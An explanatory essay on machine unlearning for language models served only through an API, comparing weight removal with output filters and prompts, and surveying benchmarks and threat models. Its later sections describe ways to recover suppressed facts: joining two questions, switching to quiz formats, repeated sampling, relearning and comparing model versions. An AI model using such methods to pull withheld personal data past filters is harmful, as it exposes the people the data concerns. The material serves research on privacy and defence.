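# When API-only access makes output-level unlearning sufficient for language models

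## What does unlearning mean when users see only a model's answers?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove something a trained AI model learned, such as one person's data or the text of a novel. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) dates the policy interest in it to around 2016 and connects it with Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a company to delete their personal data. Early research looked for ways to remove the effect of such data from a model. For language models, which generate text instead of sorting inputs into a few fixed categories, the term has also come to cover keeping certain content out of what the model writes. A provider whose customers see only answers can do this without changing the model. Researchers disagree about whether this counts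 as unlearning and about when it is good enough.

Suppose a company trains a language model on web text that includes the home address of a private person, Marta Hale of 14 Alder Lane. (Hale and the address are invented.) The model has memorised the address, so anyone who asks where Hale lives gets the right answer. Hale asks the company to make the model forget her address.

The company has no entry for Hale to delete. The model consists of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The address is stored somewhere in those weights, in a form that nobody can simply look up.

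The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. After "Marta Hale lives at", it might give "14" a probability of 0.6 and spread the remaining 0.4 over thousands of alternatives. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same question gets the same answer every time. More often it samples, which means it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so answers vary between tries. The probability of the whole address is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If these are 0.6 for "14", 0.9 for "Alder" and 0.95 for "Lane", the address has a probability of about 0.51.

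Customers use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the company's servers and receive a response. With API-only access, they cannot download or inspect the model, so Hale, and anyone looking for Hale, can judge the unlearning only by the model's responses.

### Four ways to forget an address

Removal means changing the weights so they no longer carry the information, or the influence of the data behind it. Suppression means stopping the system from revealing the information, whether or not the weights still encode it. The company has at least four options, only one of which is indisputably removal.

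The company could remove the page from its training data and train a new model from scratch, so that nothing in the new weights derives from that page. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", a phrase that Bogen and colleagues keep in quotation marks. One reason is the cost of retraining, which throws away all the computing that went into the old model. Retraining also removes only the text that the company finds. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. If a tennis club newsletter also printed Hale's address, the retrained model may still have it. Bogen and colleagues also point out that a model which has learned what phone numbers look like can produce a particular number even after its developer has deleted every record of it. The same applies to addresses. If the new model still has other text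 linking Hale to Alder Lane, and the lane has thirty houses, a random guess at the house number has a one in thirty chance of being right.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further on a small set of chosen examples, takes less computation. The company could train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about Hale's home. Or it could use gradient ascent, which runs the training step in reverse on the offending page so that each step makes the page's text less probable. Both change the weights, but it is harder to tell whether either removes anything, and the literature disagrees on how to classify them. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey that sorts methods by what they are meant to achieve, puts gradient ascent under removal and trained refusals under suppression. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper against loose use of the word "unlearning",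 puts gradient ascent under suppression, because it lowers the probability of selected outputs and does not in general guarantee the model that retraining would have produced. *SoK* also describes growing evidence that methods meant for removal work like suppression in practice. It therefore seems safer to sort methods by effect than by intention, and on the definitions above a fine-tuned model counts as suppressed until someone shows otherwise.

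The company could also leave the weights unchanged and use the system prompt, the text the model receives before each customer's question, to instruct it not to disclose the address. Liu notes that instructing a model to answer as if it lacked knowledge works best for famous subjects, because the model must have learned a subject well to do this convincingly. For an obscure person's address, the company has to include the address in the prompt to describe accurately what the model should forget, and the model may then repeat it. An instruction that gives only Hale's name avoids this risk, but it depends on the model applying it to every roundabout question.

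Or the company could install an output filter, a program that checks each answer before it leaves the server. In *Position*, a critique of the tests used in unlearning research, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a crude filter for TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. It searched each question and answer for the full name of any author on a list and, if it found one, replaced the answer with an apology. With 1% or 5% of the authors on the list, it blocked everything it should have; with 10%, it blocked 99.7%. It missed a question and answer that used only an author's last name. A customer who asks about "the Hale house" would get past the same kind of check. More elaborate filters use a trained classifier, which is harder to fool but also makes mistakes. Bogen and colleagues also point out that the operator may have to keep information in order to filter it, so if Hale asks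 the company to delete her address, it may have to store that address on a list.

Instructions and filters are both called guardrails, and they change what users receive without changing the model's weights. Bogen and colleagues think one could argue that guardrails have nothing to do with unlearning. That is a fair point about terminology, but a guardrail may still give Hale what she needs.

The two-way split also leaves out a middle ground. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of unlearning. At the lowest, called behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the content under ordinary prompts, although the knowledge may persist in the weights. At the middle level, the training data has less influence on the model's internal representations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, but some of the knowledge remains. At the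 highest, neither the outputs nor the representations contain anything attributable to the data. The survey places most gradient-based methods, the family that includes gradient ascent, at the lowest level. The same difficulty arises in work on requests about named people. According to *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), training objectives based only on outputs leave it unclear whether the knowledge has been removed from inside the model.

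### The model that never saw the page

Unlearning is usually judged against the retrained reference, the model the company would have had if it had trained from scratch on everything except the data to be forgotten. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for procedures whose result is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from this reference. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between the range of models that unlearning might produce and the range that retraining might produce. Yoon and colleagues allow the distance between these ranges to be measured in the weights or in behaviour, and most of the dispute about API-only models is over which of the two to use.

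The reference can give a wrong answer where people tend to expect it to decline. In one test, Thaker and colleagues asked about an author born in Astana on 7 February 1952, who is named Nikolai Abilov in the TOFU data. A model retrained without his records replied incorrectly that the author was renowned for historical fiction, but in the same reply it correctly named another author whose records had stayed in. The reference for Hale would probably give a plausible false address or say that it has no information, as it would for anyone else missing from its training data.

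A fixed refusal can therefore hide the address perfectly and still fail the comparison. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to deal with this problem. A classifier first checks whether a question is about the topic to be forgotten. If it is, the system adds noise to the question's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, and the unchanged model answers the garbled version. The researchers tune the amount of noise until the answers score close to what they would expect from a retrained model. Since their users can't access the weights, they aim for what they call "weak unlearning", which requires only that the system's outputs be similar to the retrained model's. This is a form of output-level unlearning, which is any unlearning whose success is defined and tested by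 outputs alone.

Output-level unlearning can mean two things. A provider may promise only that the system will not give out Hale's address, which a filter can ensure by refusing the request. Or it may make the stronger promise that the system's answers will look like those of a model that was never trained on her page, which rules out a special refusal for Hale. Most people have the weaker promise in mind when they picture a privacy complaint. But if the system refuses for Hale and for nobody else on her street, an observant customer can infer that the provider is hiding something about her.

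Removing data can require more than making the model forget a fact. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical reasoning examples that the developer had no right to use. The model may stop reproducing those examples and still solve hard problems better because of them. If the reference model, retrained without the examples, would lack that skill, the data still influences the original model, and prompting it for the examples would not reveal that influence. Training on an address is unlikely to give a model such a skill, so Hale's case is easy in this respect.

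Producing the reference for a large model takes about as much computation as the retraining the provider hoped to avoid, so most researchers test with questions instead. The forget set contains the data or questions whose answers should disappear, and the retain set contains those whose answers should survive. For Hale, the forget set might be her page or a list of questions about where she lives. The retain set would include other people called Hale and the history of Alder Lane. The boundary between the two sets is not obvious. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting Stephen King means forgetting his biography, his books, quotations from them or the films made from them. In Hale's case, someone would have to decide whether the model may still mention her town.

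Thaker and colleagues went through 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% of them tested with a forget set and a retain set. A few benchmarks, meaning shared tests, recur throughout the literature:

- Who's Harry Potter (2023) puts 300 questions about the novels to a model that should have forgotten them, and the language model GPT-4 scores the answers from 0 to 5.
- TOFU (2024) supplies 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, which researchers first train into a model and then try to take out again for 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.
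- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (2024), uses expert-level multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and lower accuracy counts as success.
- MUSE (2024) applies six criteria to models trained on books or news, among them whether the model still recites passages, whether it still answers questions about them, and whether an outsider can tell that they were in the training data.

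TOFU comes closest to Hale's request, since it concerns individual people, the records are known exactly, and researchers have enough compute to produce the retrained reference. WMDP is the furthest from it, because its questions define a dangerous subject and there is no particular page to delete. This comparison doesn't address how well any of these scores measure forgetting.

### What different people can reach

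"Users see only the answers" is an imprecise description of access. An answer may come with numbers attached, a customer may ask once or a million times, and some people have more access than the API gives. The table lists the main levels of access and what each would mean if the company had suppressed Hale's address without removing it.

| Access | What it reveals | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
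| Text answers only | A finished reply to each question | Rewording the question, changing its language or format, proposing an address and asking whether it is right |
| Answers plus token probabilities | Some or all of the model's probabilities for the next token | Seeing that "14" still ranks above other house numbers, even if the model never writes it |
| Unlimited repeated queries | The spread of answers, where the API samples | Waiting for a rare slip, or estimating probabilities by counting |
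| Saved outputs from earlier versions | What the model answered before the deletion | Reading the old answer, or inferring from the change what the company deleted (version comparison) |
| A fine-tuning service | The behaviour of a copy that the customer has trained further | Trying to bring the address back with a few related examples (relearning) |
| The weights | The whole model, including its internal representations | Inspecting it, modifying it, running it without guardrails and testing it privately without limit |
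| The provider's own staff | The weights, and possibly the training data, filter lists, logs and old versions | All of the above, and putting the original model back into service |

These levels combine. A customer with text-only access today may have saved last year's answers, including the address, and changing the model won't remove that copy.

Suppose fine-tuning has cut the chance of the model giving the correct address from 51% to 1%. Someone who asks once will most likely not see it. If the API samples afresh each time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and after 500 tries the chance is above 99%. They still have to recognise the right address among the wrong ones, which is easy if the wrong ones vary widely and the right one recurs. If the API always returns the most probable answer, repeating the question yields nothing new. If the API displays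 token probabilities, a few queries may reveal what would otherwise take hundreds.

A fine-tuning service falls outside API-only access as defined here, in which users send inputs and receive responses. People would ordinarily call it API access because the customer never holds the weights, but the customer can change how a copy of the model behaves. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, describe relearning as further training of an unlearned model on a small part of its forget set. In their tests on news articles, somewhat more than a hundred training steps could undo the unlearning. They controlled the training, which a customer of a hosted service does only in part.

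### What the adversary wants, knows and can spend

Access is one part of a threat model, a statement of what an adversary wants, can see, can do and can spend. Thaker and colleagues complain that most unlearning papers never state one, which leaves readers unable to compare their guarantees. They offer a checklist as a starting point, with four headings:

- **Query distribution.** The adversary may send deliberately corrupted text, or may choose the most damaging questions from among normal ones, or may be an ordinary user who asks ordinary things.
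- **Weight access.** The adversary can download the model or can only call an API, and may or may not be able to fine-tune it.
- **API.** The service returns scores for all possible next tokens or only the reply, limits the number of queries or does not, and gives fixed or varying answers to identical questions.
- **Time.** The adversary can still consult earlier versions of the model, or lost them when the provider carried out the unlearning.

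Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete. It covers what an adversary can do and, through the query limit, part of the adversary's budget. It omits the adversary's goal and prior knowledge, which may matter more for Hale than anything on the list.

Liu, Wang and colleagues state three goals: leaking information about individuals, extracting hazardous knowledge and extracting copyrighted text. Even leaks about individuals vary in difficulty. A stranger who doesn't know Hale's address needs the model to produce it. A former partner who already suspects Alder Lane needs only confirmation, and a hesitant or oddly specific reply might be enough. A journalist checking whether the company honoured Hale's request may not care about the address and may only want to know whether her page was in the training data. Researchers call an attempt to find that out a membership inference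 attack. A filter that catches the address whenever the model prints it protects well against the stranger and less well against the former partner, but it doesn't change whether Hale's page was in the training data.

A user's prior knowledge similarly changes the odds of disclosure. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a model reveals a person's health status even though the developer has completely removed that person's records. The model combines public facts that the user supplies in the prompt with what it learned from similar people. Someone who knows Hale's employer, her daughter's school and the length of her walk to work could likewise use a model that never saw her page to narrow down where she lives. A provider can reasonably promise that its system adds nothing from the deleted record, but not that nobody will work out the address.

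### One label, different adversaries

Computer scientists call a system a "black box" if outsiders can see only its inputs and outputs, and a "white box" if they can also look inside. Papers on unlearning use these terms for quite different adversaries.

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, assume a black-box threat model. Their adversary tries to extract the forgotten knowledge and may ask for it in any format, such as a plain question, a fill-in-the-blank item or a multiple-choice item, but may use only simple natural language, with no scrambled text or software that searches for effective prompts. Ye and colleagues call this adversary very weak and say it is closer to how people normally use a model. Thaker and colleagues restrict their experiments even further, to questions from well-meaning users on the benchmark's stated subject and in its original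 language.

In their work on embedding-corrupted prompts, Liu, Wang and colleagues also assume that users reach the model through a chat window or an API. They call this setting "gray box" instead, and they assume much more capable users. A user may receive the completed answer or the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. Some users also try to jailbreak the system by writing prompts designed to get around its restrictions, although these prompts must still resemble normal ones.

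So two research groups can both report success against people without the weights when one means a customer who rephrases a question and the other means a customer who reads probabilities and attacks the filter. Success against the customer who rephrases doesn't show that a defence would work against the one who reads probabilities. Success against the stronger attacker is better evidence about the weaker one, but it isn't proof, because a defence that Liu, Wang and colleagues tune on one style of question might still miss an unusual format.

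A study can also measure forgetting with information that its stated adversary lacks. Ye and colleagues score forgetting by the probability that the model assigns to the whole correct answer, which their own adversary, who sees only text, could not observe. The score is useful for research because it registers partial forgetting that a single reply would miss. But if the score for Hale's address falls from 51% to 20%, the effect on what users see depends on how the API chooses its replies. If it samples according to the model's probabilities, one reply in five still gives her address. If it always returns the most likely answer, the address may never appear, or may appear every time if no other answer scores higher.

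Thaker and colleagues add that a threat model should be realistic as well as explicit, and suggest that restricting access to the weights may be more realistic than restricting what people ask. That seems right for a hosted service. The company can keep the weights on its own machines, withhold the logits and cap the number of queries, but it has much less control over how someone looking for Marta Hale phrases the question.

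## Why would controlling the outputs be enough?

As long as the company keeps the weights to itself, anything a stranger learns about Hale from the model has to arrive in an answer. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, turn this observation into an argument for judging unlearning by outputs. (Thaker also led the critique of benchmarks discussed above, which is a separate paper.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

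1. Someone with API-only access sees only the system's outputs, so privacy depends on which outputs the system produces.
2. A guardrail and a fine-tuned model could both produce outputs that protect the deleted data. Researchers have recovered "forgotten" material from fine-tuned models several times, and nobody has conclusively shown that fine-tuning protects it better than a filter does.
3. If the developer released the weights before the deletion, other people already hold copies with the data inside, and no later change will reach those copies.
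4. Unlearning for the sake of privacy therefore only makes sense where the weights have stayed private, and there the provider may use whichever method gives protective outputs.

The argument also depends on three assumptions about the user:

- The user is "honest but curious", which means that they may ask about the deleted information but do not try to break the system's defences.
- They ask ordinary questions and do not adapt them to earlier answers.
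- They have no access to earlier versions of the model, so they cannot compare old answers with new ones.

These assumptions exclude many people. Someone who asks where Marta Hale lives, is refused, and then asks which street she lives on is already adapting. Thaker and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that users may be able to compare versions through an API.

The point about released weights is sound, but it covers only releases that have already happened. Private weights may leak later, and then a filter would no longer protect the information, while removing it from the weights would still help. Thaker and colleagues also limit the point to privacy. They note that when the aim is to keep harmful material away from an application's users, developers have their own reasons to switch to the cleaned-up model, so old copies matter less.

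### What simple guardrails achieved in 2024

It is an empirical question whether guardrails protect data as well as fine-tuning does. Thaker and colleagues tested some very simple guardrails on three benchmarks, using models that are now several generations old.

For the Who's Harry Potter task, Thaker and colleagues put the same instruction before each of the 300 questions, telling the model to answer as if it had never known about the books and not to reveal that it had unlearned anything. The instruction halved the familiarity score of the smallest Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. With the instruction, the 13-billion-weight version scored lower than the smaller model did after 20 steps of fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored lower than every Llama 2 model, including the fine-tuned ones. Thaker and colleagues caution that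 this compares models of different sizes, but the results suggest that instructions work better on models that are better at following them.

Some replies still revealed the information they were supposed to withhold. When the researchers asked which potion lets a drinker take on another person's appearance, the small model's reply began with a claim of ignorance but then named Polyjuice Potion.

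The instruction also affected answers to questions unrelated to Harry Potter. The table gives the small model's percentage accuracy on four general tests.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned for 120 steps | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy (school science) | 74.4 | 72.4 | 63.9 |
| ARC-challenge (harder school science) | 44.0 | 41.4 | 45.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.8 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
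| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 57.7 | 55.7 | 18.9 |

HellaSwag offers four continuations, so 18.9% is worse than guessing. Thaker and colleagues suspect that these models are very sensitive to how a question is worded. On this evidence, a provider that adds a line to the system prompt because of one complaint could make the service worse for everyone.

On TOFU, a similar instruction did not change the model's responses. The researchers therefore let the model answer and checked the answer with a filter. They tried four filters: asking GPT-4 whether the text contained information about any of the listed authors, asking an ordinary Llama 2 the same question, training a small classifier on top of Llama 2, and searching for names. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of forget questions that the system refused, and the second is the percentage of retain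 questions that it answered correctly.

| Filter | Forgetting 1% of authors | Forgetting 5% | Forgetting 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.0 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 99.6 | 92.2 / 99.5 |
| Ordinary Llama 2 | 82.5 / 75.3 | 99.5 / 9.9 | 92.5 / 21.2 |
| Trained classifier | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 97 / 93 |
| Keyword matching | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 92 / 100 |

The ordinary Llama 2's excellent result at forgetting 5% of the authors is misleading, because it also blocked about nine in ten of the questions it should have let through. Keyword matching does well because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author, and the researchers doubt that it would work in general. GPT-4 had an advantage too, since it wrote the fictional biographies. Even the trained classifier, at 97%, leaves 12 of the 400 questions in the largest forget set unblocked.

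Thaker and colleagues concede that these filters would fail TOFU's official statistical comparison with a retrained model, but they reply that an API customer never has the retrained model to compare with. That's true, but a customer doesn't need one to notice a refusal that appears only for questions about Hale.

The WMDP results are weaker. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, which contains nothing for an output filter to detect, so the researchers filtered the questions instead. They used Llama 2 to check whether a question concerned biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If it would not, the system prompted the main model to give a random incorrect answer. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 47.5% on biology, from 44.0% to 37.4% on cybersecurity and from 45.8% to 35.3% on chemistry. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice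 test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 56.6%.

RMU, the fine-tuning method released with the benchmark, lowered accuracy to 31.2% on biology and 28.2% on cybersecurity but left chemistry unchanged. Random guessing would score 25%. With a perfect filter, the model would score close to zero because it would be instructed to answer wrongly every time, so either this filter missed many questions or the model often ignored the instruction. The claim that guardrails give results "comparable to finetuning" seems fair for TOFU but generous for WMDP.

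Later work suggests that filtering can work better than those particular filters did. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted the prompted filter to a newer model, Qwen3-14B. It refused between 47% and 76% of the questions in each WMDP subject, but also 28% of MMLU questions, which it should have answered. Their own system sorts the forget examples into groups by meaning, has a language model write one refusal rule for each group, and then discards the examples. If a new question is close to any group, a language model reads the relevant rules and decides whether to refuse. This system refused at least 94% of the questions in each WMDP subject and 3% of MMLU questions. Discarding the examples also partly addresses the complaint that a filter has to store what it is meant to hide, although a rule about Hale would presumably still have to name her.

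### Removing the data does not settle the outputs

Even if a provider retrained its model from scratch, it could not promise much about what the model would say. Bogen and colleagues, who also gave the examples above of the phone number and the inferred health status, illustrate this with Spiderman. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him from an image generator's training data and retrain, but the new model might still draw something very like him by generalising from the remaining data, which might include photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Also deleting comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human figure might prevent this, but it would remove a great deal else too.

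CommonCanvas, an image model that learned about Mickey Mouse only from personal photographs, illustrates the problem. It already meets the usual "gold standard" for forgetting copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet people can still prompt it to generate him.

Users can also put deleted information back through the prompt, and the model then behaves as if it had never lost it. Shumailov and colleagues, quoted by Bogen and colleagues, call this "ununlearning." Someone could paste in the tennis club newsletter that printed Hale's address and ask for directions to her house. A model retrained without her page would give them as readily as the original. For a dangerous subject, the pasted text might be a chapter from a specialist textbook.

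Anyone who cares about what a system says has to control its outputs, whatever happens to the weights, but that doesn't mean controlling the outputs is enough. Bogen and colleagues say that suppression cannot replace removal, because information left in the weights may still surface in outputs or affect them, and they expect filters to remain imperfect.

### How newer methods control the answers

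The filters of 2024 mostly either blocked an answer or let it through. Several newer methods are designed to produce the answer that a model trained without the data would have given. In Liu and colleagues' embedding-corrupted prompts, a classifier flags the questions to forget, and the unchanged model answers a version of them with noise added to the token embeddings. Changing only the first number in each embedding is enough. The provider trains the classifier on questions to forget and questions to keep, then uses more examples to set the threshold for flagging a question.

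The provider chooses the strength of the noise, σ, in advance. It tries slightly more noise and slightly less, and measures how far the scores of the resulting answers are from those it expects of a retrained model. If d is that distance, μ the size of the trial change and η the size of the step, the update is

σ_new = σ − η × [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ.

If more noise brings the answers closer to the target, σ goes up. On multiple-choice questions, the target can be random guessing, so the method works without a retrained model.

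Liu and colleagues tuned the noise on one small model, using 100 questions written by GPT-4, and reused the setting on larger models. Across five models with up to 236 billion weights, accuracy on each WMDP subject was between 23% and 27%, and MMLU accuracy did not change. On TOFU, the answers were statistically almost indistinguishable from a retrained model's. But the classifier for TOFU had trained on the entire forget set, so the result shows how well the noise works once the classifier has recognised a question. It is much less informative about questions worded in ways absent from the classifier's training data.

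Other methods correct the logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CBD*, describe two of them. Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD) trains a small assistant model to do the opposite of what the provider wants, so that it concentrates on the forget data, and then subtracts its scores:

corrected score = main model's score − α × assistant's score,

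where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the main model has narrowed Hale's house number to "14", with a score of 6, and "9", with a score of 4. That gives "14" a probability of 88%. If the assistant scores them 5 and 1, subtracting with α = 1 leaves 1 and 3, and the probability of "14" drops to 12%. Offset unlearning uses two copies of a smaller model instead. It trains one of them for unlearning, and the difference between the two copies' scores becomes the correction to the main model.

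A provider can do all this with its own model. A hospital that rents a model through another company's API usually can't, because it receives neither embeddings nor logits. Xie and colleagues designed Controlled Behavioral Divergence (CBD) for an API that returns text and nothing else. The system starts from two copies of a small model that has never trained on the forget set. One copy, the reference, stays as it is. The other, the probe, learns the forget data while further training keeps its behaviour on the retain set close to the reference's. When a question arrives, both copies process it, and the system measures how much their predictions differ. The score is the average, over positions in the text, of

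½ [KL(reference, probe) + KL(probe, reference)],

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the score exceeds a threshold, which Xie and colleagues set using example questions, the small reference model answers. Otherwise the question goes on to the large model.

The difficulty is that forget and retain questions can be nearly identical. TOFU asks whether Adib Jarrah's works have become films, and asks the same about Femi Oluwatoyin, and only one of the two authors is in the forget set. A probe that learns about Jarrah may also change its behaviour on every question about film adaptations. Xie and colleagues therefore restrict its training to directions in the space of weights that affect forget questions much more than retain questions. For a possible direction v, they want a large value of

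(vᵀ F_f v) / (vᵀ (F_r + μI) v).

F_f and F_r are matrices that summarise how strongly small changes in the weights alter the predictions on forget and retain questions. The small term μI keeps the calculation stable, and its μ is unrelated to the one above. With 10% of the authors to forget, the final version caught 93% of forget questions and misdirected 3% of retain questions. An earlier version, which only avoided directions that mattered for retain questions, caught just 3% of forget questions.

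The next table gives the results for that test. Overlap measures how much of the true answer appears in the system's reply to a forget question, and probability is the chance that the system gives the true answer, adjusted for length. Utility combines several scores on what the system should still know.

| System | Overlap, forget set | Probability, forget set | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.9 | 78.4 | 75.4 |
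| Retrained reference | 39.9 | 32.8 | 73.1 |
| ULD | 18.7 | 75.9 | 62.5 |
| Offset unlearning | 27.0 | 75.3 | 35.2 |
| CBD | 38.2 | 28.7 | 74.9 |

CBD comes closest to the retrained reference. ULD's replies overlap little with the true answer, but that answer remains nearly as probable as before, which would matter if the API displayed probabilities. With only 1% of the authors to forget, though, ULD did better than CBD on Xie and colleagues' own measure of the trade-off between forgetting and utility. All these figures come from Xie and colleagues, who ran the competing methods themselves.

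CBD lowered accuracy on WMDP from 51.0% to 25.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 59.0% to 52.7%. The WMDP drop is probably partly because the small reference model, with 1.1 billion weights, has little knowledge of dangerous biology and scores no better than chance. The large models in both tests dated from 2023 and had 7 billion weights.

The averages also don't show how CBD fails. The 7% of forget questions that it misses go to the original model, which has memorised the answers. A fine-tuned model might be less likely to give Hale's address however the question is worded. Under CBD, most wordings would get an answer from a model that had never seen her page, but a few would get the address the company was trying to withhold. Xie and colleagues state that CBD removes nothing from the weights and assumes every question passes through the router. A hospital can arrange that for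 its own patients, but it can't control the answers the same model gives to its owner's other customers.

### Objections and replies

Yoon and colleagues ask whether it is enough for a model not to answer. They accept that it often is when the only goal is to control outputs. They say it is not enough when the request concerns the influence of the data, or when the forgetting has to survive further changes to the model.

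Their main example is the model mentioned above that got better at mathematics by training on unauthorised data. The data in this case are reasoning traces, the worked solutions that a leading company's model writes out. Some companies forbid others to use these traces to train competing models. Yoon and colleagues call a skill gained this way a derived capability, and they draw the uncomfortable conclusion that genuine unlearning must remove it whenever a model retrained without the traces would lack it.

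This is a good objection to filters. To undo the benefit, a guardrail would have to make the system worse at mathematics in general, and by the right amount. It is a weaker objection to judging by outputs, because the skill shows up in the outputs every time the model solves a new problem. Yoon and colleagues themselves propose testing for the skill by giving the model new problems from outside the forget set and comparing its results with a retrained model's. A test that only repeats the questions in the forget set would miss the skill.

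Poisoned training data raises a similar problem. An attacker may have planted examples that make the model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, and a filter that looks for the planted text may miss the misbehaviour. But Yoon and colleagues also cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such effects, so fine-tuning isn't reliable either.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, the slides for the same paper, argue that difficulty of measurement doesn't justify using the term more loosely, even if a developer can't afford to retrain a large model for comparison. They would accept a clearly stated substitute for the retrained model. The paper suggests, for instance, the last version of the model saved before it was trained on the disputed data.

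The retrained model is also not always what the person complaining wants, since it may invent an address for Hale or still give the real one. Yoon and colleagues accept this but say that preventing it is a matter of policy, not unlearning. Their definition is consistent, but Hale asked the company to stop its model giving out her address, and she would reasonably prefer a filter that blocks it to a retrained model that still gives it out.

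Ren and colleagues are more accommodating. They keep the retrained model as the standard but compare only outputs. The best system is the one whose distribution of answers is closest to the retrained model's, and methods that change only the prompt are eligible. They think the need for true removal depends on the purpose. Data protection law may require it, whereas suppression may be enough to keep harmful knowledge from users.

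*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about harmful knowledge. According to the survey, suppression is an adequate defence for copyrighted text under standard conditions, but memorised personal data requires changes to the model's internal representations, and hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the attacker. For hazardous knowledge, the survey considers attackers who have the weights as well as those who can only query the model. For personal data, it includes attackers who can retrain the model on a little extra data.

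Limiting the case to an API that accepts only questions rules out some, but not all, of these attackers. According to the survey, suppression is enough against casual extraction but not against someone who searches systematically for prompts that break it. If that is right, Thaker and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the user being honest but curious.

Defenders of output filtering can partly answer this objection by pointing out that fine-tuning fails too. The survey supports them, since it found no method that reliably achieves true forgetting. A provider that rejects a filter because it only suppresses knowledge will probably end up with a fine-tuned model that does the same, unless it pays for retraining. This is a good reason not to rank fine-tuning above filters by default, but both defences are still weak.

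## Does suppressed information stay hidden from people who can only ask questions?

The case for judging unlearning by outputs depends on users being honest but curious. Researchers have also tested suppression against more determined users, whose methods ranged from putting two questions in one message to spending over $100 to extract a novel from a commercial system. Most of what they tested leaked somewhere, but the effort required varied greatly, and some of the reported leaks are less alarming than they look.

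### Two questions in one message

In their 2024 critique of benchmarks, Thaker, Hu and colleagues began with a very simple change to TOFU's questions, each of which concerns a single fictional author. They joined the questions in pairs, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should still remember. They tested three methods: gradient ascent; preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour a refusal over the real answer; and an early version of Liu and colleagues' embedding-corrupted prompts, which uses a classifier to decide whether to garble the question.

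One message contained a request for the names of two authors, one born in Astana and the other in Accra. The preference-optimised model refused to give either name, although only the Astana-born author, Nikolai Abilov, was in the forget set. The classifier labelled the whole message harmless, so the system gave both names, including Abilov's, which it was supposed to withhold.

Over the full set of pairs, both of these methods more often made the opposite mistake of refusing everything. Gradient ascent handled pairs much better, although its answers were worse to begin with. The published scores cover only the answers the model should still have given, so Abilov's name is one example of a leak, and we have no measure of how often leaks happen. Still, a neighbour organising a street party might easily ask for the addresses of Hale and the tennis club's secretary in the same question.

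Another of their experiments recovered no suppressed information but may still matter to Hale. They took harmless general-knowledge questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material that WMDP asks models to forget. This should make the questions easier, if anything, and the original model (Zephyr, with 7 billion weights) did slightly better. After unlearning with RMU, the model's accuracy fell by nearly 30% on college biology and by 28% across all subjects. A user who noticed which words cause wrong answers could work out what the provider had suppressed.

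### The same fact in another format

After unlearning, a model can fail to answer a plain question but still give the answer in a quiz. Ye and colleagues measured this on two open models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion, which were trained to forget 200 famous people. They compared four common methods: gradient ascent, training on refusals, direct preference optimisation (DPO, the preference training described above) and negative preference optimisation (NPO). NPO lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten, much as gradient ascent does, but in a bounded and generally more stable way.

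They then asked for the facts in four formats: plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, and questions that the model had to answer letter by letter. The table shows what percentage of the correct answer's original probability remained in Llama 3 after unlearning, so lower is better. Forgetting alone can't bring the multiple-choice score to zero, because a model that has forgotten a fact will still sometimes guess the right option.

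| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58 | 51 | 80 | 85 |
| NPO | 53 | 47 | 80 | 83 |
| Refusal training | 42 | 66 | 94 | 81 |
| DPO | 51 | 73 | 96 | 88 |

Refusal training worked best on plain questions, the format it trains on. It had almost no effect on multiple choice, where the probability of the correct letter fell only from 71% to 67%. If the API samples its replies, a customer would get the right answer at roughly these rates.

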